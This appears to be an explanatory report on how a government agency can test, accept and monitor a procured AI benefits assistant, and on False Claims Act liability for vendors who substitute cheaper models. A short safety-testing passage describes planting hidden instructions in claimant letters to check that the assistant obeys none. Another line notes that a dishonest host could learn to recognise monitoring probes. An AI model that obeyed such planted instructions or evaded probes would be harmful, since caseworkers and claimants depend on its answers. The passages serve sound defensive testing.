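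| Step | Who runs it | Access needed | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write requirements | Contracting officer and caseworkers | Past cases | Two caseworkers agree on which of 20 sample answers break the rule | Rewrite before inviting bids |
| 2. Evidence before award | Agency evaluators | Bidders' records, trial logins | Every model listed; no serious error in 59 cases | Drop the bidder |
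| 3. Identity and lineage | Technical staff or a shared test centre | Hashes or signed hardware reports, otherwise a reference account; C-Letters' weights | Hashes match, or no repeated alarm; parents match the list | Get the logs; withhold acceptance |
| 4. Task tests | Caseworkers, with a statistician | Ordinary caseworker login | At most 5 serious errors in 1,049 cases | Integrator fixes it; one retest on new cases |
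| 5. Safety retests | Agency and integrator | Complete system, with each layer separable | No planted instruction obeyed; limits on other failures | Fix, then repeat steps 4 and 5 |
| 6. Signed baseline | Contracting officer and integrator | Settings, hashes, test records | Settings match the tested system; both sign | No acceptance |
| 7. Repeat tests | Agency | Logins, logs, old and new versions | Daily and quarterly results below alarm levels | Roll back or suspend |

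### Requirements that a system can fail

A government cannot test a system against a requirement to be "accurate and reliable", because nobody can say which answer would violate it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists subjective and untestable requirements among the main difficulties in testing autonomous systems. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Maven programme started without well-defined requirements, and officials then found that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables.

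The benefits agency could define a serious error as an answer that would lead a caseworker relying on it to decide a claim wrongly or miscalculate a payment by more than $50 a month. It could then require that fewer than 1% of cases contain a serious error. If two caseworkers mark the same sample answers and disagree about which errors are serious, the definition needs more work, because the integrator's lawyers would probably dispute it too.

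The agency also has to secure testing terms before it places the order. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool for planning against natural disasters through an existing contract, because a new one would have taken too long. Officials told GAO that the existing terms did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award. GSA's clause gives agencies a right to test, but each agency still has to set its own pass mark and state what happens if the system fails.

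### What to demand before award

TAIRC, which researches AI evaluation, points out in *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* that an agency can receive hundreds of pages from a vendor and still not know which model and settings produced the results in them. It recommends a dated configuration record that connects the vendor's documents to the exact service on offer. For the benefits assistant, the record should cover the three models, the system prompt, the filters and the version of the benefits manual. The agency should also ask for the bill of materials and the developer's test reports, including the settings used in each test.

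A short trial is more useful than most of these documents. The agency could run the same 59 closed cases, with personal details replaced, through every bidder's system on the same day. If a system makes no serious errors, the agency can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below 5%. That isn't enough evidence to accept a system, but the trial would screen out weak bidders. Marking would take about 20 hours per bidder, assuming 20 minutes a case.

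Caseworkers should also do the 59 cases without the assistant, so that the agency can tell whether the assistant is an improvement. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, but retired it after deciding that it did not improve enough on existing methods to justify its cost. Maven's managers now award small contracts to several vendors and test their products before buying more.

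At delivery, the agency checks that it has the models it was promised. If the host provides hashes or signed hardware reports, the agency checks those. Otherwise, it compares the service's answers with those from a reference account. It also checks the deposited weights of C-Letters against those of its declared parent. If repeated tests raise an alarm and the integrator's logs don't explain it, the agency should not accept the system.

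### How many cases are enough?

If a system makes serious errors at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system makes serious errors in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing none in a test falls below 5% when the test reaches 299 cases. An agency that sees no serious error in 299 cases can therefore reject a serious error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Such a test would pass a system with a 1% rate less than one time in 20, but that doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular system is good enough.

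A rule that allows no errors is hard on sellers. A system with a true error rate of 0.2%, five times better than the contract requires, still has a 45% chance of making at least one serious error in 299 cases. The agency can make the test fairer by allowing a few errors and using more cases. If it allows c errors, it needs enough cases that

Σ (from k = 0 to c) C(n, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. The sum is the chance that a system with a 1% error rate makes c errors or fewer.

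| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a system with a 0.2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 98% |

All five tests protect claimants equally well against a system with a 1% error rate. The tests with more cases are less likely to reject a good system by chance, which helps both the integrator and the agency that needs the tool. The agency has to choose the row before testing starts. If it starts with 299 cases, sees one error and only then decides to continue to 473, the chance of accepting a bad system rises above 5%.

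The result applies to the mixture of cases in the sample. If a third of the 1,049 cases involve tenancy agreements and the assistant makes two serious errors on them, the agency can be confident only that the assistant's error rate on tenancy agreements is below about 1.8%. To apply the 1% limit to each type of document, the agency would need a full test for each.

Even a 1% rate of serious errors may be too high for a large agency, because at 1,000 cases a day it would mean ten such errors. Caseworkers will catch some of them, and the agency can measure what share by planting known wrong answers in a training exercise. If caseworkers catch 70%, about three errors a day would still reach claimants.

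### What spoils the result

The arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the agency takes 30 claimants' files and asks ten questions about each. If the assistant misreads one pay slip, it may get several of the ten answers wrong for the same reason. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of questions by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions per file and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same file go together. With ten questions and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 300 questions are worth only about 81 independent cases. If all the answers are right, the agency can rule out an error rate above 3.6%, but not one of 1%.

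Leaked test cases do more damage. Suppose an assistant makes serious errors in 2% of ordinary cases, twice the limit. It has a 0.2% chance of getting through 299 new cases without a serious error. If the integrator has already seen 250 of those cases and corrected the assistant's answers to them, only 49 are still new, and the chance of passing rises to 37%. If the integrator has seen and corrected all 299, the assistant will pass, and the agency will learn nothing about how it handles new claimants.

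The same thing happens if the integrator repairs the errors from a failed test and the agency runs the same cases again. A retest needs new cases, and the agency should limit the number of attempts. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing each test, so it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memorandum M-25-22, says agencies must use their own data for independent tests and vendors should not have access to it. With a hosted system, the agency can keep the cases from the vendor only until the test starts, because it has to send them to the vendor's machines. It can still withhold the correct answers, but it should not reuse the cases in later tests. The agency would need about 2,300 cases in the first year for the trial, the acceptance test and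 four quarterly samples of 299. A large benefits office closes that many in days or weeks, but a small one may have to share cases with neighbouring offices.

Markers make mistakes too. If they wrongly record a serious error in 0.5% of cases, a perfect system has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a recorded serious error. A second caseworker should therefore mark every alleged serious error without knowing the first one's decision. Someone should also re-mark a random sample of the answers that passed, because a tired marker can overlook an error.

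### Safety tests of the whole system

The safety tests should run on the complete system, with its real prompt, filters and documents, and at the precision the host will use. For the kinds of AI it covers, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) similarly requires testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and to consider the effects of compressing or converting the model.

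For the benefits assistant, the agency could hide instructions in 299 letters and require that the assistant obey none of them. The 1% figure means less here than in the task test, because attackers try many wordings and reuse the one that works, rather than choosing letters at random. The agency should therefore also give a skilled tester a week to try to break the system, and prevent the assistant from approving claims or changing records by itself.

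Other tests need fewer cases. The agency could require the assistant to summarise 59 ordinary medical letters without refusing any, and to alert the caseworker to every one of 59 letters in which a claimant mentions suicide. The agency should also send some letters twice, changing only the claimant's name or nationality, and look for differences in the answers.

Any repair changes the system, so the agency then has to rerun the safety tests and repeat the task test on new cases. For example, if the integrator adds a stricter filter to stop the assistant from obeying hidden instructions, the filter may also remove a sentence about a claimant's disability.

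### The signed baseline

Once the system passes, the agency and the integrator sign a record of what they tested. It should contain the version of every model, any hashes they have, the system prompt, the filter settings, the substitute model, the documents, the test dates and the scores. The agency also keeps the system's answers so that it can detect changes later by comparing new answers with them.

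The agency can keep its unused test cases secret from the integrator by putting them in a sealed file and including the file's hash in the signed record. If the parties later argue about a failed test, the agency can open the file and prove that it wrote those cases before the dispute began.

### Watching for changes

After acceptance, the agency can send the system the same 20 questions every working day. It should first run them many times on the accepted system to measure how much the answers normally vary. Suppose that each question gets an unacceptable answer 2% of the time. If three or more unacceptable answers out of 20 set off an alarm, the agency will get nearly two false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to four reduces that to about one every six or seven years.

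An alarm set at four unacceptable answers a day has a 59% chance of detecting a change that makes 20% of answers unacceptable on the first day, and a 93% chance within three days. A change that raises the rate only from 2% to 5% would go undetected for about three months on average. The agency can cut that to about four weeks by also raising an alarm when at least seven of the week's 100 answers are unacceptable, which adds roughly one false alarm every five years.

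After an alarm, the agency should repeat the probes the same day and ask the integrator what changed. The probes can detect only changes that affect the answers to those 20 questions, so they should cover every type of document. The agency also needs new cases every quarter because a dishonest host could learn to recognise the probes.

A government could run a full retest whenever a quarterly sample of 299 cases contains three or more serious errors. A system that still has a 0.2% error rate would trigger a retest in about 2% of quarters, and one whose rate has risen to 3% would trigger it in more than 99%. The four samples total 1,196 cases a year, which is enough to confirm that the system meets the original 1% limit if they contain no more than six errors.

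Pinning versions prevents many of these changes. The order should name the exact version of each model, and the integrator should turn off automatic upgrades and ask before changing the prompt or the documents. Pinning can't prevent every change, as the changed substitute behind Claude Fable 5 shows, and providers eventually retire every pinned version.

The agency therefore needs access to the successor model before the old one is withdrawn, so that it can run the same new cases through both. Suppose the models differ on 14 cases, with the old model right on 12 and the successor right on two. If the models were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the old model would occur only about 0.6% of the time, so the successor is probably worse at this work.

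Marking 1,049 cases takes about 350 hours, which would occupy roughly three caseworkers for the 30-day overlap that GSA's clause sets as a target for a major version. For a minor version, with a 15-day overlap, two caseworkers could mark 299 cases. If the new version fails, the agency needs either a right to stay on the old one or enough caseworkers to work without the assistant for a while.

### What federal agencies must do

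OMB requires civilian agencies to test proposed AI systems before award "to the greatest extent practicable". Their contracts must let them evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year, and vendors must give them the access and time to do it. OMB encourages agencies to adopt some of the most useful protections but doesn't require them, such as making vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short.

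OMB sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to test such systems before deployment, assess their likely effects and monitor them afterwards. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment. An agency without access to the model must test it another way, such as by sending questions to the service and studying the answers. The agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

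OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding benefits claims, or when it translates an interaction that directly informs an agency's decision. The benefits assistant may do both. OMB's definition can apply with or without human oversight, so it may cover the assistant even if caseworkers make the decisions.

### What agencies have done so far

The deadline for these safeguards was April 3, 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot uses as not high-impact, which exempted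 them from the safeguards. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice were among the agencies that had published no update.

The easiest way to avoid the tests may be not to label a system high-impact. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm counted more than 50 civilian AI uses related to purchasing or administration, only one of which was labelled high-impact. Timm is a lawyer who represents contractors and objects to the duties GSA wants to impose on them, and some of the 50 uses were probably minor. But VA's inspector general made a similar criticism in June, saying that VA had not classed its chatbot, VA GPT, as high-impact because its leaders "equated use of AI chat tools to using a search engine". An agency could easily describe the benefits assistant in the same way.

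GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies and interviewed officials there and at the Commerce Department. Officials at all five had trouble deciding how to test AI and finding experts to help. None of the four buying agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. For example, FEMA staff found that a system for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not record the problem. FEMA continued with the vendor for another year and has since retired the system. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, but the buyers include some of the government's most experienced in AI.

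### Shared test centres

GSA's USAi lets agencies compare models without building their own platform. Bordoloi (2026) reported in June that more than 25 agencies were using it and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. GSA officials told GAO that they run leading models through a set of performance tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

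CAISI signed an agreement with GSA in March. The two will write guidelines for testing before deployment and build tools that agencies can use to measure performance afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). MeriTalk reports that CAISI will also choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing.

A shared centre is also a sensible place for the few people who know how to check a model's identity. But NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet because AI services vary so much. And a central team can't tell whether an answer about a tenancy agreement is right under the benefits rules, so caseworkers have to judge that.

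State governments put more emphasis on finding out where vendors use AI. In StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026), Georgia's chief information officer describes contract terms that require vendors to disclose whether and how they use AI. Maine asks vendors for a setting that turns AI off if a security problem arises. GovRAMP, which vets cloud products for state and local governments, notifies participating agencies when generative AI is added to the part of a product that handles their data. An agency can use such a notice to decide when to test, and a setting like Maine's would let it turn the AI off if the test goes badly.

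### Cost, secrecy and delay

The strongest objection to the plan is that agencies don't have the staff. Most of the work needs caseworkers, who are easier to find than data scientists, and one statistician can write a plan that many agencies reuse. At 20 minutes a case and an assumed $60 an hour, marking 1,049 cases costs about $21,000, and each quarterly sample costs about $6,000. The first-year total is about 11% of a $400,000 order, before the cost of preparing cases, second marking and safety tests. An agency can afford this for a system that helps decide people's income, but not for every office tool.

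Sellers can fairly object to secret tests if they don't know what counts as failure. The agency can deal with this by publishing its definition of a serious error, the marking guide, the mix of documents and some sample cases, and keeping only the real test cases secret. If the system fails, the integrator should be able to see the cases it failed and appeal the marking to someone who did not run the test. The agency should then retire those cases. TAIRC also warns that an independent test can still be a bad one, because an agency can choose unrepresentative cases or measure the wrong thing.

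Testing also delays help for claimants if the assistant would shorten their wait for benefits. But VA leaders told GAO that contracts under the ordinary purchasing rules can take two years to award, so a month of acceptance testing would add about 4% to that time. The agency can also test while it waits. Caseworkers could decide real claims as usual while the assistant answers the same questions in the background, and a marker could compare the two sets of answers.

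OMB exempts pilots from the high-impact requirements if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. A pilot in one office would let some claimants benefit early, but its contract should contain an end date and the pass mark the system must meet before it is expanded. Otherwise the agency may expand the system nationwide without anyone having tested it.

### Smaller and larger plans

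The plan should depend on the harm a wrong answer can cause. The table compares the benefits assistant with two other invented purchases: a tool that summarises public reports for office staff and an aid that proposes targets to soldiers.

| | Report summaries | Benefits assistant | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on serious errors | 5% | 1% | 0.1% or lower, in each important condition |
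| Acceptance test | 59 cases without a serious error | 1,049 cases with at most 5 | 2,995 without one for each condition, plus simulation |
| Testers | Staff who will use it | Caseworkers and an independent reviewer | Military testers independent of the programme |
| Identity and lineage | Signed list of models | Checks at delivery and after alarms | Weights held by the government and checked at every start |
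| New versions | Notice and a quick check | Side-by-side test | Full test before any use |

For the report tool, the agency can skip the daily probes and most of the safety tests, as long as staff still check a summary against the original before relying on it. If someone later wants to use the tool on claimants' letters, the agency has to start testing again with the larger plan.

For the targeting aid, no number of ordinary test cases that a government can afford is enough. Testers would need 29,956 cases without an error to show an error rate below one in 10,000. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It recommends adding simulation, mathematical proofs that rule out some kinds of failure, and instruments that record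 why the system made a decision. It also warns that a representative set of cases can be counterproductive when the system must work in very rare events. A school next to a military building is rare in a random sample of images, so testers have to include many such scenes on purpose.

The Pentagon's manual for operational testing calls for a separate set of test data that developers never see. But the manual, issued in December 2024, excluded generative AI until test methods matured, and the guidebook published two months later left most coverage of generative AI for future editions. The procedures therefore fit an image classifier much better than a language model such as Claude.

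U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Pentagon to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 1, 2027, and to use it to assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The framework must include procedures for using other agencies' assessments, which could save a lot of repeated testing of general abilities. The Pentagon would still need its own tests of the assembled weapon system. A commander who receives a new model before June 2027 will have to rely on whatever test plan the programme wrote for itself.

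## Who is liable when the delivered AI is not what was promised?

If the benefits agency finds in the third month that the assistant no longer runs on Model A, it should turn first to the reseller, which holds the contract. The agency has to show only that the contract promised Model A and that it received something else, not that the reseller lied or was careless.

### What the contract gives the agency

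FAR 52.212-4, the long-standing clause for commercial purchases, lets an agency test a delivery and refuse one that doesn't meet the contract. The agency can also make the seller repair or replace the product, or perform the service again, at no extra charge. If that doesn't work, the agency can keep the product at a lower price. For example, if the agency paid $400,000 for the assistant and the same product on a cheaper model would be worth $300,000, a fair reduction would be about $100,000. If the seller fails to perform, the agency can terminate the contract for cause.

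Acceptance takes away some of these rights. Under the government's standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except for latent defects, fraud and gross mistakes that amount to fraud. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed. An 8-bit copy of Model A would probably qualify, because tests of a model's answers often miss it. If the reseller had delivered a different model altogether, the reseller could argue that the agency should have noticed, because an audit costing a few dollars would have exposed the substitution.

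A model swap in the third month is not a latent defect, because the agency had the right model when it accepted the system. The agency would have to argue that the reseller failed to perform that month's service. The order should therefore require Model A for the whole term, not only at delivery.

These remedies mostly concern the price. Once the agency has accepted a product, the commercial clause normally frees the seller from paying the indirect costs of a defect, unless an express warranty covers them. If the wrong model led caseworkers to deny 200 valid claims, the agency would probably have to pay to reopen them.

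The agency usually has no contract with the integrator, the cloud host or Model A's developer, so it normally can't sue any of them for breach. It has to claim from the reseller, which claims from the integrator, which claims from the host. Each contract may have its own cap on liability. If the reseller owes the agency $100,000 but can recover only $30,000 from the integrator, it has to pay the other $70,000 itself, which could put a small firm out of business.

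An agency can reduce this problem by requiring the integrator to sign a promise directly to the agency. Bidders will agree to this most readily while they are still competing for the award. A large developer has little reason to sign anything extra for a $400,000 order, but GSA could ask for such a promise when it negotiates for the whole government.

### The four elements of a False Claims Act case

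The False Claims Act can reach firms that have no contract with the government, because it covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. The claim is often an ordinary invoice. The government has to prove that the claim was false, that the defendant knew, and that the falsehood was material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. To recover more than fixed penalties, the government also has to prove a loss.

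A claim can be false because of what it leaves out. In the leading case, *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the parents of a Massachusetts teenager who had died alleged that the clinic treating her had billed Medicaid for services such as "family therapy" without disclosing that most of its counsellors had no licence. The Supreme Court held that a claim can be false if it makes specific statements about a service and an omission turns them into misleading half-truths.

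An invoice for "Model A, version 2.1, 40 million tokens" is misleading if a cheaper model produced half of the tokens. An invoice for "AI services, October" would be much harder to call false because it doesn't specify a model. The agency can improve its position at no cost by requiring the model's name and version on every invoice.

Knowledge can mean actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), pharmacies had reported their retail prices to government programmes as "usual and customary", although they had discount schemes for their customers. A lower court ruled for the pharmacies because somebody could reasonably have read the phrase their way. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that knowledge depends on what the pharmacies themselves believed when they submitted their claims.

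Under that rule, the vagueness of "built on Model A" doesn't necessarily protect an integrator. If its managers billed for a 4-bit copy while believing that the phrase ruled one out, they acted knowingly, even if their lawyers later find an innocent reading. But honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness are defences, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *USA v. C.W. Roen Construction* (1999).

The Court called the test for materiality "demanding". A government that orders guns doesn't need to specify that they must shoot, because any seller knows that this matters. But if a contract for health services required American-made staplers, a clinic that used foreign ones would not automatically have committed fraud. Labelling a term a condition of payment helps the government's case but doesn't by itself prove that the term is material.

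The agency's case would be strong if the substitute came from DeepSeek, whose models civilian agencies may not buy, or if Model A cost several times as much as the substitute. It would be weaker if the substitute were an 8-bit copy that scored within half a point of the original. A cover-up can also help prove materiality. The North Carolina Bar Association's *Triple Canopy and Evolving Standards of Materiality* discusses a security contractor that allegedly falsified the scorecards of guards in Iraq who had failed a marksmanship test. An appeals court reasoned that the contractor would hardly have done so if it thought the government didn't care.

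Finally, the defendant pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each violation. The penalty has been between $14,308 and $28,619 since July 2025, according to Phillips & Cohen's *False Claims Act Penalties Annual Increase for Inflation*. If the benefits agency overpaid by $100,000 across 12 false monthly invoices, the total would be

3 × $100,000 + 12 × $14,308 = $471,696

at the lowest penalty, and $643,428 at the highest. Either sum is more than the agency paid for the assistant.

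### Three ways to get the wrong model

The table applies the four elements to three versions of the benefits purchase. In the first, the integrator told the reseller that it had moved to a cheaper model, and the reseller kept billing for Model A. In the second, a setting left over from a trial sent half the letters to a cheaper model, although the integrator had signed a statement that they all went to Model A. In the third, the cloud host replaced Model A with a 4-bit copy at the full price and told nobody.

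| | Reseller lied | Integrator never checked | Host swapped the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Yes, every invoice | Yes, although the reseller believed its invoices | Yes, if the order rules out quantized copies |
| Knowledge | Reseller had actual knowledge | Only if the integrator ignored warnings | Host probably; reseller and integrator no |
| Materiality | Strong | Strong | Depends on how much worse the copy is |
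| Damages | Difference in price | Difference in price for half the letters | Difference in value, perhaps small |
| Breach of contract by the reseller | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition as the false claim |

In the second version, liability depends on what the integrator had noticed. If nobody there suspected anything, the integrator was careless, and the agency has only its contract claim against the reseller. But if an engineer had seen odd charges for a cheaper model and asked to investigate, and a manager refused, that looks like deliberate ignorance. The Supreme Court describes deliberate ignorance as knowing of a substantial risk that a statement is false and avoiding the steps that would confirm it.

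A better-written contract makes carelessness harder to use as a defence. The agency could require the integrator to state every quarter that a named employee has compared the routing logs with the order. If nobody made the comparison, the integrator knows its statement is false, even if it doesn't know which model is running.

In the third version, the host never billed the government, but it may have caused the reseller to send false bills. The Supreme Court decided a similar case in 1976, *United States v. Bornstein*, in which a subcontractor supplied falsely branded electron tubes for Army radio kits. According to Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *False Claims Act Penalties*, the Court counted the subcontractor's own acts, not the prime contractor's invoices, to set the number of penalties. A host that changed one setting might therefore owe a single penalty, however many invoices the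 reseller sent.

The host also has defences that the subcontractor in *Bornstein* lacked. Its terms may allow it to change a model's precision, and it may not know that a government is paying. The integrator can remove the second defence by telling the host in writing that the work is for a federal agency.

In the third version, the reseller and the integrator are innocent only until they learn of the swap. If the reseller then keeps billing for Model A, its new invoices are knowingly false. It also can't safely keep the earlier overpayment. The U.S. Code (2010) counts an overpayment as an obligation to the government, and knowingly avoiding that obligation is a separate violation. In March 2026, a jury applied this part of the False Claims Act to a contractor that had avoided paying for lost government property, and set damages at $15 million before any tripling, according to Gibson Dunn's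 *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

### Why employees bring most of the cases

A private person, usually an employee, can sue under the Act on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The court keeps the complaint secret for at least 60 days while the government investigates and decides whether to take over the case. Employees filed a large share of the record 1,297 such suits in fiscal 2025, and JD Supra reports that whistleblower suits produced more than 77% of that year's settlements and judgments by value. Those settlements and judgments totaled over $6.8 billion, although The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that this includes large judgments still on appeal.

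These suits could be especially useful against model substitution, because an engineer at the host can see which model is running and the agency can't. But the government can have a suit dismissed even after it has declined to join. The Fifth Circuit upheld such a dismissal on November 13 in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), a case about COVID-19 vaccine trials. Whistleblower suits also face constitutional challenges. The Eleventh Circuit rejected one such challenge in September, but three Supreme Court justices have encouraged others, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*.

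### The cybersecurity settlements

The nearest precedents for a misdescribed AI model are cases about contractors' computer security. A common clause in defence contracts requires contractors that hold sensitive military information to implement 110 NIST security controls. Contractors have mostly assessed their own compliance. In three recent cases, the Justice Department alleged that a company had billed for defence work, or caused others to bill for it, without meeting these requirements.

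| | LOGZONE | Honeywell Aerospace | Swiss Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 2026 | September 2026 | December 2025 |
| Payment | $507,144 | $2,042,519 | $421,234 |
| Restitution within that sum | Not announced | $972,628 | $146,231 |
| Period or orders | May 2021 to March 2025 | April 2020 to December 2023 | Nine purchase orders, 2022–2023 |
| How it came out | Government audit | Former employee's suit | Former quality-control manager's suit |

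LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, gave itself the maximum cybersecurity score of 110 in October 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). Government assessors later scored it at −170, on a scale that goes down to −203. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that no whistleblower was involved.

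Swiss Automation is the most useful example for a government that buys through intermediaries. The company made metal parts for defence contractors and held technical drawings of those parts. The Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* describes the allegation that Swiss Automation knew the security rules applied to suppliers as well as to prime contractors, and caused false claims by not following them. A cloud host or a fine-tuning subcontractor could face the same argument if someone had passed the agency's requirements down to it.

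None of these cases depended on hackers stealing anything. In *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*, the Justice Department alleges that the missing controls "could lead to" the loss of sensitive information. The government had paid for work on protected systems and, in its view, had not received it. Similarly, the benefits agency would have to show that it paid for Model A and got something it would not have paid the same price for, but it wouldn't have to find a claimant who lost money because of the wrong model.

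The Justice Department has also applied the Act to flawed products, not only to contractors' own networks. Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over gene-sequencing systems with security flaws that it had sold to agencies, according to Mondaq's *False Sense of Security*. Nightwing was a party to the settlement in the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, although it bought the business after the alleged conduct had ended. A firm that buys an AI integrator should therefore check what the integrator promised its government customers.

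Settlements are weaker precedents than judgments. LOGZONE, Honeywell Aerospace and Swiss Automation settled allegations without a finding of liability, so no court decided whether the missing controls were material. In its agreements with Honeywell Aerospace and Swiss Automation, the Justice Department gave up its breach-of-contract claims over the conduct in question, but kept the right to claim for defective products and to bar the companies from new government contracts (debarment).

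### No known case about a substituted model

There is apparently no public complaint or settlement under the False Claims Act over a company selling the government one AI model and delivering another. Fina and Suzor's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, from November 2025, still discussed AI cases as something to come. The nearest American case may be the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 complaint against Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools. The commission alleged that Evolv had exaggerated what the scanners could detect, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. It was a consumer-protection case about the scanners' performance, and nobody disputed which model they contained.

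Fina and Suzor expect every element to be hard to prove for AI. A seller can argue that a wrong answer was an honest error, that it didn't know how its model would behave, or that the agency accepted some inaccuracy when it bought a new technology. These arguments are serious obstacles when the seller has promised "high accuracy". They matter much less when it has promised Model A, version 2.1, because either that model was running or it wasn't, and an agency that tolerates a 1% error rate hasn't agreed to a different model.

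Fina and Suzor's warning about evidence applies to both kinds of case, because the model may no longer exist in its original form by the time the parties reach court. Honeywell's former employee sued in March 2022, and the company settled in August 2026. Some cloud hosts keep requests for only 30 days, or not at all. The ordinary time limit for suing under the Act is six years, so the agency should require the integrator to keep routing logs for at least that long.

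### Does liability keep sellers honest?

The threat of paying three times the loss deters a seller only if the seller thinks it might get caught. Suppose an integrator would gain $100,000 by using a cheaper model and would have to pay $471,696 if caught. On those figures alone, cheating is profitable unless the chance of getting caught is at least 21%. Actual settlements can be milder. Honeywell Aerospace paid 2.1 times the restitution and Swiss Automation paid 2.9 times. If the restitution was roughly what each company had gained, a firm expecting similar terms would be deterred only if its chance of getting caught was at least 48% or 35%, respectively. Debarment, legal fees and lost customers make cheating less attractive, especially for a firm that depends on government work. Still, an agency that never tests its models can't expect much protection from the law.

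Sellers can also protect themselves by promising very little. A promise of "best efforts", the standard in much of GSA's AI clause, is hard to prove false, and so is a claim that a product is "built on leading models". The SuperValu decision helps the government only if it can find out what the seller believed, which usually takes internal messages or a witness.

The agency can also damage its own case. Under Escobar, if the government pays a claim in full when it actually knows that the seller broke a requirement, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material. An alarm from the agency's daily test questions gives it only a suspicion. But if the integrator's logs confirm the swap and the agency keeps paying full price for six months, the reseller will argue that nobody cared which model was running. If the agency has good reasons to continue, such as a backlog of claims,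 it should tell the reseller in writing that the wrong model is a breach, set a date for correcting it, and withhold the difference in price.

Business groups argue that the Act is too harsh. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* describes a legal brief that warns that liability for unstated promises invites "bounty-hunting" and leaves contractors unsure what could get them sued. Engstrom (2016) replied in *Supreme Court's Decision in Universal Health Services v. U.S. ex rel. Escobar* that his data on past suits contradicted the claim that such cases had increased sharply. But his data are more than ten years old, and whistleblower suits have since reached a record number.

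The worry about small sellers is reasonable, though the knowledge requirement partly addresses it. A reseller that passed on the integrator's statement in good faith should not owe triple damages, but it may have to pay lawyers for years to show that. If it settles, it may also have to pay the whistleblower's lawyers. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $350,000 for its former employee's legal costs, almost as much as the benefits agency's whole order.

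In July 2026, to reduce the burden on small and mid-sized firms, the Pentagon suspended a plan to require more than 100,000 businesses to get outside certification of their computer security. The security requirements still apply, according to Nixon Peabody's *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gaps* (2026). Many small contractors will save the cost of an assessor but remain liable for false security scores that an assessor might have caught early.

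For AI, an agency could treat small sellers more fairly by asking each firm to vouch only for what it can see. The reseller would promise to pass on documents unaltered and report any change it hears about. The integrator would vouch for the model name, settings and routing, and the host would vouch for the weights it loads. If the assistant runs on the wrong model, an investigator should be able to use the firms' signed statements and logs to find where the false information entered the chain, and an honest reseller would have evidence to offer on the first day.
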